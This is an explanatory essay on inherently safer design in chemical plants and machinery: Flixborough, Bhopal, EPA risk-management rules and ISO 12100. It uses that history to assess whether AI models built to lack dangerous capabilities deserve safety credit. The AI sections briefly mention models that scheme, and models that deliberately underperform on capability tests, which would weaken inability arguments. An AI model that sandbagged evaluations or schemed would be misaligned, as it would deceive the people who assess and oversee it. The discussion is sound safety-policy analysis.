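# Inherently safer design as a precedent for building dangerous capabilities out of AI models

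## What are inherent safety, passive safety and designed inability?

In inherently safer design, engineers try to remove or reduce a hazard before they turn to equipment and rules to control it. The approach took shape in the chemical industry in the 1970s, when the British safety adviser Trevor Kletz gave a lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak". Designers of machinery and nuclear reactors use related ideas, and some regulators have rewarded designs that follow them.

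Some AI developers now attempt something that looks similar. They try to build a model that lacks a dangerous capability, such as the knowledge needed to help make a biological weapon. Developers more commonly build a capable model and put guards around it. Whether leaving the capability out deserves the same reward is hard to discuss without a few terms, most of which come from engineering and fit AI imperfectly.

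### Hazard and risk

A puddle on the floor is a hazard because someone could slip on it. A barrier across the doorway leaves the puddle just as slippery but makes it unlikely that anyone will slip. *Hazard and Risk*, a guidance page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), uses this example to distinguish hazard from risk, which depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. With the barrier in place, the hazard remains but the risk is small. Mopping the floor removes the hazard, so the barrier is no longer needed.

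The chemical engineer Dennis Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, defines a hazard as a physical or chemical characteristic that could harm people, property or the environment. By this definition, eliminating a hazard requires changing the material or the conditions of its use. Chlorine, for example, is toxic to breathe no matter how well its cylinder is made.

The definition needs stretching to cover AI, since a model's ability to explain how to culture a pathogen is not a physical or chemical property in the ordinary sense. The stretch seems reasonable because the ability belongs to the model, can lead to harm, and stays the same when a safeguard restricts its use. It is less clear whether the absence of an ability is as firmly a property of a model as toxicity is of chlorine.

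### The hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists rank the things an employer can do about a hazard. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* gives the ranking of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, with the preferred option first:

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution swaps in something safer, such as plant-based printing ink for solvent-based ink.
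3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people, by means of barriers, ventilation or modified equipment.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on who may enter an area.
5. Personal protective equipment covers gloves, hard hats, respirators and the like.

The levels are ordered by how much each depends on equipment and people performing correctly. Once a hazard is removed, no exposure can occur, so no device has to trip and no one has to remember anything. Substitutes and engineering controls also work without much human action. The bottom two levels need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. A respirator, for example, protects only a worker who wears it properly every time.

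CDC makes some qualifications that also apply to AI. A substitute can bring its own risks, so someone has to compare them with the old ones. Elimination and substitution are hard to fit into an existing process but may be the cheapest option at the design stage. The best engineering controls are ones that users cannot modify or interfere with, which is harder to achieve with a model file that anyone can download and edit than with a bolted steel guard.

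### One tank, four kinds of safety

Process engineers use a related scheme with four categories for safety measures: inherent, passive, active and procedural. If a pump fills a storage tank with flammable solvent, for example, the danger is that the tank overflows and the spill catches fire.

The inherent measure is to replace the solvent with water. The tank can still overflow, but the spill only wets the floor. This example comes from Hendershot's *Rethink your approach to process safety* (Chemical Processing, 2007).

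If the process really needs the solvent, the plant can build a dike, a low wall around the tank that holds whatever spills. This is a passive measure. The solvent can still escape and burn, but it stays inside the wall, and the wall does its job merely by being there. (Nuclear engineers use "passive" more widely, and include some systems that need a signal or power only to start.)

An active measure would be a switch one foot below the top of the tank that stops the pump when the liquid reaches it. This works only if the sensor registers the level, the signal arrives and the pump responds, possibly years after anyone last tested the system. A procedural measure would be an operator who watches the level and shuts off the feed in time, which works as long as the operator is present, trained and paying attention.

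Reliability usually falls in that order, though Hendershot notes that it does not always. Real plants combine all four. The usual method is to accept the hazard and add layers of protection until the chance that all of them fail together is tolerably low, and Hendershot credits this method with a large improvement in the industry's safety record. The objection to it is that the hazard remains. Layers decay when maintenance slips, and an accident can take a route that nobody foresaw. Inherent measures can also put an absolute upper bound on the size of a release, even if every other protection fails, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of a West Virginia pesticide plant.

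The categories can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a runaway reaction can reach a pressure of 120 pounds per square inch and the plant runs it in a vessel built for 200. Hendershot classes the vessel as passive because the pressure still arises and the steel only contains it. The National Research Council notes that some engineers would call the same vessel inherently safer. When the US Department of Homeland Security asked for a formal definition, the Center for Chemical Process Safety answered in *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010) that no clear boundary exists.

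That definition also makes "inherently safer" a comparison between technologies with respect to a stated hazard. A technology that is inherently safer with respect to one hazard may be worse with respect to another. For example, replacing a solvent with water removes a fire hazard, but a process that ran on solvent at atmospheric pressure may need high pressure to run on water, which adds a pressure hazard. The term "inherent safety" is therefore best reserved for cases where the choice of materials and design concept eliminates a named hazard.

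Inherent safety is also hard to undo, which matters a good deal for AI. The Center's handbook, which the National Research Council quotes, requires the reduction in hazard to be "permanent and inseparable" from the process. Hendershot likewise says that nobody can defeat an inherent measure without altering the process itself. For example, someone can disable a level switch in a moment, but would have to change the plant to make a tank of water a fire hazard.

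### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model gets its abilities from training on examples, so a designer can't remove a capability by deleting a part from the design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer assembles an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and runs it through the model, which predicts each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units, to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of the model's knowledge of chemistry, French or computer code comes from this stage, and the developer can influence it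 through data filtering, which means removing material on a dangerous subject from the collection before training starts.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests. Others can fine-tune it to add a speciality such as reading X-rays. Fine-tuning can be cheap. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model.

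The remaining two routes do not change the weights. A user can paste a laboratory manual into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request, and the model can then use the manual even though it was not in the training data. A developer can also connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer on which it can run programs. Engineers call the software that connects a model to its tools scaffolding, and good scaffolding lets a model do things it cannot do alone.

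Filtering acts on the first route and leaves the other three open. Who can use them depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can control who fine-tunes the model and monitor users' requests. With an open-weight model, such as the Inkling models that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in 2026, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and alter them. Safeguards are easier to remove from such a model, and its developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

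### Safety cases and the inability argument

In several industries, a company that wants to operate something dangerous has to write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context, and says they are common in aviation and nuclear power. Safety cases also appear in the safety policies of leading AI developers, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026).

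*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, which it illustrates with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe wherever it is. In a control argument, the robber is capable of theft but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but is firmly committed to the law. A deference argument relies on a security firm's word that the diamond is safe.

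What follows builds on the inability argument. To make this argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways that users, or the system itself, could cause a catastrophe if all restrictions were removed. For each way, the team designs a proxy task, a harmless test chosen so that a system that fails it could not do the real thing. For example, the proxy for helping a terrorist who wants bioweapon instructions could be scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. The developer then fine-tunes the system on human demonstrations of the proxy task, to bring out any hidden ability, and checks that it still fails.

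Three further claims must hold, and they are the argument's weak points. Fine-tuning must draw out whatever ability the system has, which it may not do if there are too few demonstrations or if an advanced system deliberately underperforms. The system must not gain the ability after release, which is hard to guarantee when outsiders can train it. The red team must also be roughly as inventive as the people it imitates. To address these weaknesses, Clymer and colleagues recommend establishing a margin of safety by showing that the system also fails at much easier versions of the task.

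They rated the argument strong in the confidence it could give but weak in scalability, meaning how far it applies to more powerful systems. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. In early 2024 they could still describe existing systems as apparently incapable of causing a catastrophe in any plausible setting. That changed during 2025, when, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, multiple developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

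### Designed and tested inability

The infant in the analogy is harmless because it is weak, not because anyone made it harmless, and it will grow. Most inability arguments about AI have likewise relied on tested inability, in which evaluators find that a finished model fails certain tests and infer that it lacks the capability, whatever the reason. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making this argument. The institute also thinks confidence in the argument should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold, because doubts about whether the tests measure the right thing then start to matter.

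Google DeepMind built a safety case of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model could do severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend) only if it were both highly skilled at stealth and aware of its own situation. It said tests on proxy tasks showed that Gemini fell short. Six outside reviewers assessed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They doubted that severe harm requires stealth, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any concealment. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its scaffolding and tools. Their most relevant objection here was that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the developer would be working to increase one of the abilities whose absence the case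 relied on.

A model has designed inability when it lacks a dangerous capability because its developer built it that way. Developers can try to do this in three main ways: filter the training data, remove the capability from a trained model (unlearning), or build a model for a narrow purpose that never calls for the capability. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes control through training data and control through changes to a model's weights or internal representations from guardrails placed around the finished system. Guardrails can block a dangerous answer, but the model behind them could still produce it. Learned refusal, which counts as trustworthiness in the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, also leaves the model able to produce the answer.

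A model can have both kinds of inability, and a model designed to lack a capability still needs testing, because a training-data filter may miss documents or the model may piece together what the filter removed. A test result covers only the tasks that somebody thought to try. If the model also never saw the relevant material, there is some reason to expect it to fail on untried tasks too, though how strong a reason is an empirical question.

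Developers have two reasons to want a designed inability to count as inherent safety. First, general weakness disappears as models improve, whereas a gap in one subject might survive in a model that is strong at everything else. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes research on whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. Second, a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use or recall it, so any safeguards have to be in the weights themselves. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited data filtering to justify releasing weights openly, but the institute found in its own tests on protein models that the effect of filtering does not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

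### Two senses of credit

"Credit" can mean two things, and a developer may get one without the other. In the weaker sense, an assessor accepts a feature, such as a model's ignorance of virology, as part of the safety argument. In the stronger sense, the feature also relieves the developer of some other duty. The National Research Council allows for such relief, saying that active controls are unnecessary where an inherent measure controls the hazard. But it also warns plant operators never to assume that one inherently safer process lets them stop worrying about the rest of safety management.

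Clymer and colleagues give an AI example of relief, which they offer as the reasoning behind a security commitment that Anthropic made in 2023. Under their rule, a system is likely safe if either it cannot replicate itself autonomously, or its weights are secure and its developer monitors its actions well enough. A developer who establishes the inability can do without both the security and the monitoring. An open-weight model cannot meet the second condition, so the argument for its safety depends entirely on inability.

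The stronger sense requires better evidence. If an assessor wrongly accepts a feature, the other protections are still there when it fails, unless the assessor has also waived the requirements for them.

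## Why did chemical engineers come to prefer removing a hazard to controlling it?

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works near Flixborough, in eastern England, and killed 28 people. The works made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, through a row of six reactors. Two months earlier, staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe gave way, and tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped, formed a cloud of vapour and exploded.

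The obvious lesson was that a qualified engineer should check every modification to a plant. Kletz, who then worked for the chemical company ICI, asked instead why the plant had so much cyclohexane in it. Only a few per cent of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass through the reactors, so the plant had to keep pumping the rest round. A more efficient reaction would have needed less liquid, so the same broken pipe would have caused a smaller leak.

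Hendershot dates the first statement of inherently safer design to a paper Kletz published in 1978. The core of the argument is that a plant with only a small stock of a hazardous chemical can leak only a small amount. This holds even in accidents that nobody foresaw, such as the failure of a badly made temporary pipe.

Kletz thought engineers had neglected this approach because safety specialists saw a design only after chemists and process designers had settled the reaction and the size of the vessels. By then, the specialists could only add equipment. He also thought the approach would often be cheaper, since smaller vessels cost less and need less protective equipment.

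### The four strategies

Engineers now usually sort inherently safer designs into four strategies: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. Hendershot gives real processes for each.

Minimising means keeping less of the dangerous material or energy. A European company used phosgene, a gas once used as a chemical weapon, to make ingredients for other chemicals. It produced the phosgene in a separate process and stored many tons of it before using it. Engineers then developed a continuous process that could start up quickly and make phosgene of acceptable quality on demand, so the gas went straight to the process that needed it without being stored.

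Substitution means using a less hazardous material or reaction. For many years, manufacturers used the Reppe process to make acrylate esters, which go into paints and adhesives. The process required acetylene (flammable and reactive), carbon monoxide (toxic and flammable), nickel carbonyl (toxic and a suspected carcinogen) and hydrogen chloride (toxic and corrosive). Most producers now start by oxidising propylene instead. Hendershot calls the new route inherently safer than the old one, but not inherently safe, because propylene is flammable.

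Moderating a hazard means using the same material in a milder form or under milder conditions. One plant that used pure ammonia to neutralise acid switched to a 28% solution of ammonia in water. If the solution leaks, it releases less gas than pure ammonia would, and the hazardous cloud can reach as little as a tenth as far downwind, depending on the weather and the leak.

Simplifying a process means removing complexity that makes mistakes more likely. A company that made methyl acetate, a solvent, used a reactor, an extraction column and eight other columns. It redesigned the process so that the reaction and the first separation took place in a single column, followed by two more. The redesign also removed the pipes, flanges and instruments that had served the old equipment, which left far fewer places where something could leak or an operator could turn the wrong valve.

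Simplification doesn't quite fit with the other three. The first three change how much harm the material could do, but simplification mainly makes an accident less likely, so it reduces the risk more than the hazard. Of the four, only substitution routinely eliminates a hazard. The phosgene plant, for example, still had phosgene in its pipes while it was running.

### Bhopal

The disaster at Bhopal, in central India, made Kletz's argument hard to ignore. On the night of 2 December 1984, gas escaped from a pesticide plant run by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It killed several thousand people and injured hundreds of thousands.

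The gas was mostly methyl isocyanate (MIC), which is very toxic and reacts violently with water. The plant made MIC from phosgene and methylamine, then reacted it with naphthol to make the insecticide carbaryl. MIC was therefore an intermediate, and the plant stored it so that one half of the process could keep running when the other half stopped. One tank held about 40 tonnes.

Water got into that tank. (How it got there is disputed. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, and others blamed the washing of nearby pipes.) The water and the MIC reacted and gave off heat, which sped up the reaction, until the pressure forced open a relief valve. The plant had several safeguards against this:

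- A refrigeration system could keep the MIC cold enough to slow any reaction. The plant had shut it down months before.
- A scrubber could neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda. It was on standby, and was in any case too small for a release of this size.
- A flare tower could burn the gas. Workers had disconnected it while they waited to replace a length of pipe.
- Water sprays could knock gas out of the air, but they did not reach as high as the vent.
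- A spare tank could have taken some of the MIC. Nobody transferred any.

The Bhopal plant had many layers of protection on paper, and multiplying each layer's chance of failing would have given a very small chance that they would all fail together. That calculation assumes the layers fail independently. But the plant was losing money, and its managers' cost cuts weakened maintenance, staffing and refrigeration at the same time.

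A smaller stock would have reduced the harm without any of these devices. If the tank had held one tonne, at most one tonne could have escaped. That much MIC could still have killed people nearby, but it could not have produced the cloud that covered much of the city. It would also have given off far less heat in total. DuPont showed that a smaller stock was possible when, after the disaster, it built a process in Texas that made MIC and used it up immediately, much like the on-demand phosgene process.

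The stock of MIC was also avoidable. The same three ingredients make carbaryl without forming MIC if phosgene reacts with naphthol first, and the product then reacts with methylamine. This route removes the hazard of MIC but still uses phosgene, another poison gas.

Layers of protection can work when a company maintains them, and many plants have stored dangerous intermediates for decades without a disaster. Bhopal shows only what happens when the maintenance stops. But people living near a plant usually can't tell whether its refrigeration is on. The size of a tank is much easier to check, and budget cuts don't change it.

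### Moving the hazard somewhere else

Storing less of a hazardous chemical can create a new problem. Suppose a plant uses 100 tonnes of a toxic liquid each month. With a 100-tonne tank, it could take one delivery by rail, but with a 10-tonne tank it needs ten by road. The smaller tank cuts the worst possible tank leak to a tenth, but workers connect and disconnect a hose ten times as often, and a lorry could crash on any of the ten journeys. Some of the danger has moved from the plant's neighbours to people along the road, who may not know about it.

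Companies can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Hendershot describes a company that used ethylene oxide, which is toxic and explosive, and relied on shipments and a large storage tank. It built its new plant next door to the ethylene oxide producer and took the chemical by pipeline, which eliminated both the tank and the shipments. But this works only for a company that is free to choose a new site.

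Refrigerants are the best-known case of one hazard exchanged for another. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or light hydrocarbons, which variously poisoned people, corroded metal or caught fire. In the 1930s manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which did none of these things and so solved the problems engineers then had in mind. Decades later, scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and governments began to phase them out. Some home refrigerators have since gone back to a flammable hydrocarbon, isobutane, but in amounts as small as 120 grams. This combines substitution with minimising, which limits how much can burn.

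The usual reply to cases like this is that people should have called CFCs safer with respect to a named hazard, not "safe." CFCs were safer than ammonia with respect to fire and poisoning in the 1930s, and they still are.

This reply saves the claim but makes it less useful. If one design is safer with respect to fire and another with respect to toxicity, engineers can't use the rule "choose the inherently safer design" to decide which to build. Someone has to weigh fire risk against toxicity and guess which hazards are still missing from the list. Regulators who wanted to require inherently safer design ran into this problem.

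### Three versions of a legal duty

New Jersey passed its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act soon after Bhopal. Since 2008 the state has required every site covered by the act to review inherently safer technologies for its processes and report which are feasible. Owners who reject a feasible option must explain why, but the state does not require them to adopt it.

Contra Costa County, which has several oil refineries on the eastern side of San Francisco Bay, went further in a 1998 ordinance. Refineries and chemical plants there must adopt inherently safer systems to the greatest extent feasible, and must document their reasons for judging any system infeasible. How much the ordinance requires therefore depends on what counts as feasible, which the company judges first and county officials then review.

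The federal government was slower. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for sites that hold large amounts of listed toxic or flammable substances. In 1995 the EPA asked for comments on requiring inherently safer technology, but it left the requirement out of the program's original rules. In 2017 it added a duty for paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturers to analyse safer options. The agency says it paused key parts of the 2017 rule and that most of them never took effect. It repealed the duty in 2019 and brought it back in stronger form in March 2024.

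The 2024 rule has three steps, which EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) sets out before proposing to remove most of them:

1. Petroleum and chemical manufacturers with processes in the program's strictest tier must evaluate safer technologies and alternatives. They must consider inherently safer options as well as passive, active and procedural ones.
2. A smaller group must also assess whether the inherently safer options are practicable. A site belongs to this group if it is within a mile of another petroleum or chemical site in the program, if it is a refinery that uses hydrogen fluoride to make petrol components, or if it has had a reportable accident since its last hazard analysis.
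3. The same group must then put at least one measure into practice. This can be an inherently safer measure, a passive one, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces risk at least as much as a passive one would.

Unlike New Jersey's duty, the federal one requires some sites to act, but its third step does not require an inherently safer measure. A company can keep the dangerous chemical and build a better wall around it, or use enough alarms and training to protect people as well as a wall would. The rule thus applies the hierarchy of controls' order of preference when a company studies its options, but relaxes it when the company chooses one.

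The EPA's rule drew criticism from both sides. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Finalizes Critical Chemical Disaster Prevention Rules* welcomed it but called it too narrow, because only about 11% of sites in the program had to do even the first step. (The draft had covered 5%.) The American Chemistry Council, a manufacturers' group, called the analysis an unnecessary burden, as Chemical Processing's *EPA Introduces Overhauled Accident-Planning Rules for Chemical Plants* (2024) reported. In May 2024 the council and five other business groups challenged the rule in a federal appeals court, through the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petition for Review* (2024).

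### The 2026 proposal to cut the federal duty

After the change of administration in 2025, EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule, and it published a proposal on 24 February 2026. Existing sites would no longer have to do any of the three steps. New processes in the strictest tier would still need the first step, the evaluation, regardless of industry. EPA would also collect data on which safer designs companies considered, which they adopted, and why they rejected the others.

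Treating new processes differently makes sense because inherent measures are hard to fit into an existing plant. EPA estimates that modifying or replacing a refinery's hydrogen fluoride unit costs between $50 million and $900 million. Still, most of the plants that could have an accident in the next decade already exist.

EPA's main argument is about cost. It estimates that requiring sites to implement the measures would cost $168.7 million a year, about two-thirds of the total for the 2024 rule. Accidents at the affected sites cost an average of about $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023, so the measures would have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for themselves, or 75% with the cost of the required studies. EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half of it.

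The arithmetic is right, but the $278 million is a poor measure of the benefit of inherently safer design. EPA acknowledges that the figure omits some kinds of damage. More importantly, it is an average over ten years in which no American chemical plant had a disaster on the scale of Bhopal. The main benefit of storing less of a hazardous chemical is that the worst possible accident is smaller, and an average over years without such an accident can't measure that benefit. The rule still might not pay for itself. Finding out would require estimating the probability of a very large release, which is difficult.

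EPA also argues that existing prevention programs are working. Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of registered sites also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, but the accident rate still dropped from about 12 per thousand sites to about 7. The agency adds that most accidents with offsite effects happened at sites that would not have to act.

That last point is weaker than it sounds. The group's 662 sites, roughly 6% of the total, had 91 of the 335 accidents with off-site effects, or 27%. Their accident rate per site was about six times the rate elsewhere. Part of this difference arises because a recent accident is one way a site qualifies for the group. Even so, the figures suggest that the 2024 rule targeted roughly the right sites.

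Opponents of the proposal use other numbers. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, counts more than 2,800 incidents at sites in the program since 2004, with 113 deaths and 20,150 people injured or seeking treatment. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, cites a report that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. This increase could be consistent with EPA's falling totals, because it includes only the more harmful accidents and may cover different years. Neither set of numbers shows how many of the accidents a safer technology would have prevented.

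The agency's third argument concerns moving hazards, which it calls risk shifting. A new chemical or a redesigned process can bring dangers that the evaluation missed. An option that looks best against equipment failure may look worse against a flood or an attack, so it's unclear which option a company should call practicable. EPA concludes that owners are best placed to decide, and that it can use enforcement to require changes at individual sites with poor prevention programs.

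Owners know their plants best, but some of the harm from a release falls on other people, which is the usual reason for regulating hazardous sites. Enforcement after an accident also comes too late for the kind of accident that worried Kletz. The risk-shifting argument seems stronger against a rule that requires a particular technology than against one that requires a study and lets the company choose among several kinds of measure.

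New Jersey and Contra Costa have both had a duty for years, but their experience has not settled this. EPA has drawn three different conclusions from it. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates in places with such duties were no lower than the national rate, and used this to justify repeal. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to show anything. In 2026 it says that the data are limited and the effect is hard to assess, and counts the lack of evidence against the duty.

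The 2022 reading seems the soundest. If New Jersey would have had one accident a year without its duty, and the duty prevented half of them, the state would have had about five accidents in a decade instead of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The state is also a small sample. Insider NJ's *US EPA ISSUES NEW RULES TO PREVENT CHEMICAL DISASTERS* (2024) puts the number of sites there under the federal rules at about 90.

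EPA had not finalized the proposal by the autumn of 2026. It took comments until 11 May, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), and EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page, updated in August, lists no final version. Earthjustice still described it as a proposal in late September. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reported that EPA expected to finish in late 2026. Until it does, the 2024 rule stands, and sites have until 10 May 2027 to comply with the duties on safer technology.

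### Credit for holding less

During this dispute, the federal program was already rewarding smaller stocks in another way. The program covers a site only if one of its processes holds more than the threshold quantity of a listed substance. For hydrogen fluoride, which EPA describes as lethal at 30 parts per million in air, the threshold is 1,000 pounds. A site that cuts its stock below the threshold, or switches to a substance that isn't listed, no longer has to file a risk management plan, model a worst-case release or meet the program's prevention rules for that process.

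This is credit in the stronger sense, because the feature relieves the owner of other duties. It is also close to automatic. The owner doesn't have to argue that the process is safe, and EPA doesn't have to judge whether a safer technology is feasible. The only question is how many pounds are in the process, which an inspector can check. (The capability thresholds in some AI developers' safety policies work in a loosely similar way, but a capability is much harder to weigh.)

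A site that stays above the threshold can still benefit from cutting its stock, because a smaller worst-case release can move a process into the lightest of the program's three tiers. A process qualifies for this tier, which has minimal requirements, if it has had no accident with off-site consequences in five years and its worst-case release would not reach any homes, schools or other public places. When calculating the worst case, a company may count a passive measure such as a dike if it would survive the accident, but must assume that active measures such as automatic shut-off valves do not work.

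A site below the threshold still has a general legal duty to manage its chemicals safely. The threshold applies to one substance in one place, so it misses hazards that have shifted to another substance or place. The Office of Management and Budget notes in its entry on the 2026 proposal that the proposed action does not address releases from vehicles or releases of substances that aren't on the list. If a site gets below the threshold by ordering small loads more often, the program no longer covers its tank, and it doesn't cover the extra lorries either.

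EPA's figures don't show how many sites have changed chemicals to take advantage of this. The number of registered sites fell by 886 between 2014 and 2023, but EPA gives no reasons for the fall. Some sites may have found a safer process, and others may have closed or begun to hold smaller stocks.

*Preventing Toxic Terrorism* (2006), an older survey by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, is more informative. It reported that 284 facilities in 47 states had switched to less dangerous chemicals or processes, or moved to safer locations, since 1999. It estimated that, as a result, at least 30 million people no longer lived within reach of a toxic cloud from these sites. About half of the facilities that reported a cost spent less than $100,000. Many of the facilities surveyed were water and sewage works that had replaced chlorine gas, and their managers cited security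 and the safety of neighbours as well as relief from regulation. The regulatory threshold was therefore one motive among several, and the survey can't show how many facilities would have switched without it.

The 30 million figure also counts people who could have been exposed in the worst case, not accidents prevented. But removing a chemical from a site does change the worst case there. The Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, DC, used to keep railway wagons of liquid chlorine a few miles from the Capitol. Within months of the attacks of September 2001, it had replaced the chlorine with bleach. A wagon of chlorine can no longer leak there, although the bleach manufacturer may still need chlorine.

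## What must a machine designer do before adding guards and warnings, and is the same asked of AI developers?

American chemical rules let a company study inherently safer options and then choose something else. European machinery law is stricter, because a manufacturer must first try to eliminate a hazard through design and may use guards and warnings only for whatever hazard remains.

ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, gives the designer three steps in order: inherently safe design, then safeguarding and complementary protective measures, then information for use. *3-step Method*, a guide from the sensor maker Keyence, separates these steps from the measures that users of the machine take.

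ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the committees that write product standards, sets out the same order for products in general. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It discourages committees from using "safe" as a label, because readers may think it means free of all risk. A "safety helmet", for example, should be called a "protective helmet".

### Taking a press through the three steps

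Suppose a manufacturer is designing a small power press that stamps brackets out of flat steel. The operator slides a steel blank between the two halves of a die, the upper half comes down, and the operator takes out the bracket.

Before choosing any protection, the designer assesses the risk. The designer first defines the machine's limits, which include its intended use and the ways people will predictably misuse it. For example, someone will reach into the die to free a stuck bracket even if the manual forbids it. The designer then lists the hazards at every stage of the machine's life. IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, gives the stages as transport, assembly, use and scrapping. For each hazard, the designer estimates how bad an injury could be and how likely it is. The main hazard here is that the die can cut off fingers, and the operator's hands go near it thousands of times a week.

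The designer must first look for a design in which the press can't crush a finger. If the die opens by only 6 millimetres, a steel blank fits into the gap but a finger doesn't. The press is as strong as before, but ISO still counts this as inherently safe design, which includes reducing risk through the shape of the machine or the way people work with it, as well as eliminating hazards outright.

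If the bracket has deep bends, however, the die may have to open by 40 millimetres, which leaves room for a hand. The designer then takes the second step, safeguarding. One option is a gate with an interlock, which prevents the press from starting until the gate is closed. Another is a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when a hand breaks one.

The curtain has to be far enough from the die for the press to stop before a hand reaches the die. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the press takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 40 centimetres away. If the brake wears and the stopping time rises to 0.3 seconds, the hand travels 60 centimetres and can reach the die while it is still closing.

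An emergency stop button is a complementary measure. European law accepts it as a backup to other safeguards but not as a substitute for them. This makes sense for a press, because the operator's hand is probably already in the die by the time anyone hits the button.

The third step is information for use. The manual and the labels on the press explain the remaining dangers, how often to test the curtain and the brake, and what training and hearing protection the operator needs.

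After each step, the designer checks whether the risk is now low enough and whether the new measure has created another hazard. For example, an automatic feeder would keep hands away from the die, but its rollers could catch a sleeve. The designer would then have to assess the rollers and take them through the same three steps. In the flowchart in Mitsubishi Electric's *Melsec iQ-R Series*, a manual for industrial controllers, if all three steps leave too much risk, the designer goes back to the beginning and sets new limits for the machine. The manufacturer might decide to sell the press only for automatically fed steel strip, with no loading by hand.

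An earlier edition of the standard (ISO, 2003) justified the order by how well the measures last. Measures built into the machine "are likely to remain effective", whereas even good safeguards may fail, and people may defeat them or ignore instructions. The press's light curtain, for example, depends on a brake that wears, but a 6-millimetre opening should still be 6 millimetres after ten years, and anyone can check it with a ruler. A draft ISO revision keeps the three-step method.

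### Where the law sets the order

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 made this order a legal duty. As Pilz's *Principles for the safe design of machinery* explains, a manufacturer must assess the risks and then deal with them "in the order of priority established in section 1.1.2(b)". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. (The version first printed gave 14 January, and a correction moved the date.) The same section number now appears in the regulation's Annex III, where the manufacturer must apply three principles "in the order given":

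1. Eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks, through inherently safe design and construction.
2. Take the necessary protective measures against risks that the design cannot eliminate.
3. Inform users of the risks that remain, and of any need for training or protective equipment.

The order applies to every machine the regulation covers. If the state of the art puts some objectives out of reach, the machine must come as close to them as possible, so a manufacturer can still make presses even though presses crush things.

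### What a manufacturer gains by removing a hazard

Most of the regulation's detailed requirements apply only if the corresponding hazard exists in the conditions the manufacturer foresees or in foreseeable abnormal situations. If nobody can reach the moving parts of a press, for example, the manufacturer doesn't need an interlocked gate in front of them. This is credit in the stronger sense, but the manufacturer must still carry out the risk assessment, apply the three principles, mark the machine and supply instructions.

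Presses also have a numerical threshold, similar to those for stocks of hazardous chemicals. The regulation lists hand-loaded presses for cold metal among its higher-risk machines only if their working parts can travel more than 6 millimetres and move faster than 30 millimetres per second. The maker of a listed press can certify it without an outside body only by following harmonised standards (or equivalent specifications from the European Commission) that cover all the relevant requirements. This condition does not apply to a press that stays within either limit. An inspector can easily measure travel and speed.

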